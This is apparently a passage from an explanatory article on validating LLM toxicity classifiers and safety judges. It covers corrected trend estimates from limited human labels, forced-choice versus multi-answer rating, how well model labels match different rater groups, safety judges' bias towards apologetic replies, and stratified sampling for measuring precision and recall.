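
The predictions alone show toxicity rising from 7% in top-level comments to 9% in deep replies, while the corrected estimate falls from 8% to 6%. The human labels alone give 7% for both groups. The difference doesn't appear there because, by chance, the sample of deep replies included more suspicious comments than average and the sample of top-level comments included fewer. A real estimate would need far more than 200 labels.

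The corrected estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, because the chance of selecting each comment is known. Poor predictions only make the estimate less precise. Threadsafe also needs fewer labels because it selects more of the comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict.

Yue and Vance tested the method by simulating audits on collections that people had already fully labelled. The typical margin of error on the news comments was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

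The method estimates the answer the human raters would have given, so any problem with the question they answered remains. The original crowd saw each news comment on its own and called 7.2% of a set of about 9,900 replies toxic. When other researchers also showed raters the preceding comment, those raters called 1.2% of the same replies toxic.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Even with the full context, a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable but have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a study of such cases, compares this forced choice with letting raters select every answer they find reasonable.

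A comment's label can depend on whether raters choose one label or mark every label they find reasonable. Suppose three of ten raters choose "toxic" and seven choose "not toxic". If a comment needs half the votes to count as toxic, this one is labeled "not toxic". But if 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the expected share of raters who find "toxic" reasonable is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the label becomes "toxic".

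Forcing people to choose one label can also change which model looks best. Suppose people consider both answers reasonable for a sarcastic comment but usually choose "not toxic" when they have to pick. Model A rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. Model B rates both answers as reasonable but picks "toxic". Only A matches the human label, although B's ratings are closer to what people think of the comment. A platform that wants to hide anything many people could reasonably call toxic would do better with B.

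Guerdan and colleagues found that which of five models performed best on Civil Comments depended on how they interpreted the human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the most forced-choice labels. But when the researchers assumed that at least 30% of "not toxic" votes came from people who would also have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small, a cheaper model, made decisions closest to the human ones. At 30%, Claude's decisions were about a third less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

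The 30% is an assumption, because nobody had asked the Civil Comments raters for every answer they found reasonable. When the researchers asked the models both kinds of question, the equivalent figure ranged from 4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Mistral Small. A figure of 30% is therefore possible for people, but the models' results don't confirm it.

The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine models. The model chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with the researchers' own measure. These comparisons also depend on assumptions about what human raters would have accepted.

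The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". The "hard to say" option in Civil Comments isn't defined clearly enough, since a rater could choose it because both answers fit or because the comment made no sense. Where forced-choice labels already exist, people can rate a small part of the collection both with and without forced choice. In the experiments, about 100 texts rated both ways were enough to choose models almost as well as with complete data.

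### Whose views the labels reflect

A majority label can also hide differences between groups of raters, so a model that matches it might mostly reflect the views of the largest group. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested this by comparing models' labels with those of individual raters instead of the majority. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets, two on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness, with three prompts each.

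The raters' gender, race and education made little difference to how often the models agreed with them. The estimated probability that a model would agree with a group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, and the group it agreed with more varied by dataset. The models agreed slightly more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. They tended to agree more with men on Wikipedia comments and less on the other three datasets.

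Disagreement among the human raters was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with one of them. Part of the reason is arithmetic. When raters split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", no label can match more than half of them. The same model will therefore look better when tested on clear-cut comments than on contested ones.

Which model agreed more often with individual raters also depended on the dataset. Llama did better than GPT-4o mini on the offensiveness dataset but worse on the other three. A forum can't assume that the best model on a published benchmark will also be the best match for its own users.

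These results are evidence against large, general biases towards one group, but they don't rule out narrower ones. Brown and colleagues combined all non-white raters into a single group, and averages over all texts could hide strong disagreement about a few, such as comments in a particular dialect.

Models can also differ from people of every group. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had 17 pairs of students and three large models rank chatbot replies by how harmful they were. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the models' agreement was 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. The students also found more of the replies harmful than the models did, the opposite of Haiku's error on news comments. A model's tendency to be too strict or too lenient on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

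### Apologies and other superficial features

An experiment much like the pronoun one tested safety judges, which are language models that decide which of two chatbot replies is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judges pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to answer. The same harmful content followed the apology, so the correct verdict was a tie.

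In a second test, the researchers used replies from two chatbots and added the apology to all the replies from one of them. They measured how much this changed the share of comparisons that chatbot won. Positive numbers in the table mean that a judge favoured the apology.

| Judge | Same reply with and without the apology | Change in a chatbot's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 points | +15 points |
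| GPT-4o | +83 points | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 points | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 points | +6 points |
| Command R Plus | −2 points | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 points | −8 points |

The first column is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the apologetic copy, minus the share in which it preferred the original. The effect was much smaller when the replies differed in substance, but a 15-point effect could still decide which of two similar chatbots looks safer. Swapping the order of the replies affected some judges even more, shifting results by up to 29 points. Several judges marked replies down for citing a fake source. Longer wording made little difference in the second test.

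A judge can have a high agreement score even if it relies on apologetic wording. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so in many test sets the safe replies are also the apologetic ones. A judge that rates every apologetic reply as safe would then agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement were not necessarily less sensitive to such features, and that larger models were not always more robust than smaller ones. Combining carefully chosen judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

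Most judges gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test at temperature zero, though GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B changed 3.1% to 5.7% of theirs. Claude 3 Haiku was among the consistent judges but still strongly preferred apologies.

All 11 judges are now old, and order effects don't arise when a model rates one comment at a time. But the test is easy to adapt for a forum, for example by adding "with all due respect" to clear insults and checking whether their scores fall.

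### What a sound validation needs

A validation sample should reflect how rare toxic comments are on the forum, because the same error rates give much lower precision there than on a balanced test set. A random sample may contain too few toxic comments to measure recall, so it is often better to sample flagged and unflagged comments separately and weight the results by each group's share of all comments.

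Suppose a model flags 20,000 of a forum's 100,000 comments, and people label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged comments. They find 110 toxic comments in the flagged sample (22%) and 15 in the unflagged sample (3%). Scaled to all 100,000 comments, these rates imply that the model caught 4,400 toxic comments and missed 2,400, so its recall is about 65%. Pooling the 1,000 labels without scaling them would give 110 / 125 = 88%. Because the sample contains only 15 missed comments, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 53% and 77%.

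A model's agreement with human labels should also be compared with how well people agree with each other, since they don't agree perfectly either. If each comment has at least four raters, a forum can measure how well one rater agrees with the majority of the others, and then how well the model agrees with that same majority. On the news comments, Haiku agreed with the majority much less than a single rater did.

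Labelling part of the sample twice shows how much of the disagreement is random. Repeating the labelling after a model update, with the same prompt and comments, shows whether the model has become stricter or more lenient.

Finally, the forum should calculate the rates of false alarms and missed comments separately for different kinds of comment. Useful divisions include replies and top-level comments, comments with and without "you", quotations, mentions of particular groups, and each language or dialect its users write in. Smaller differences take more labels to detect. A hundred harmless comments of each kind would be enough to show a difference like Haiku's, between false-alarm rates of 12% and 51%, but reliably detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 8% would take about 1,000 of each.

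If there is a difference, rewriting some of the comments can show whether the feature itself causes it, as it did with "you". People should rate the rewritten comments too, in case the rewriting changed how toxic they are.
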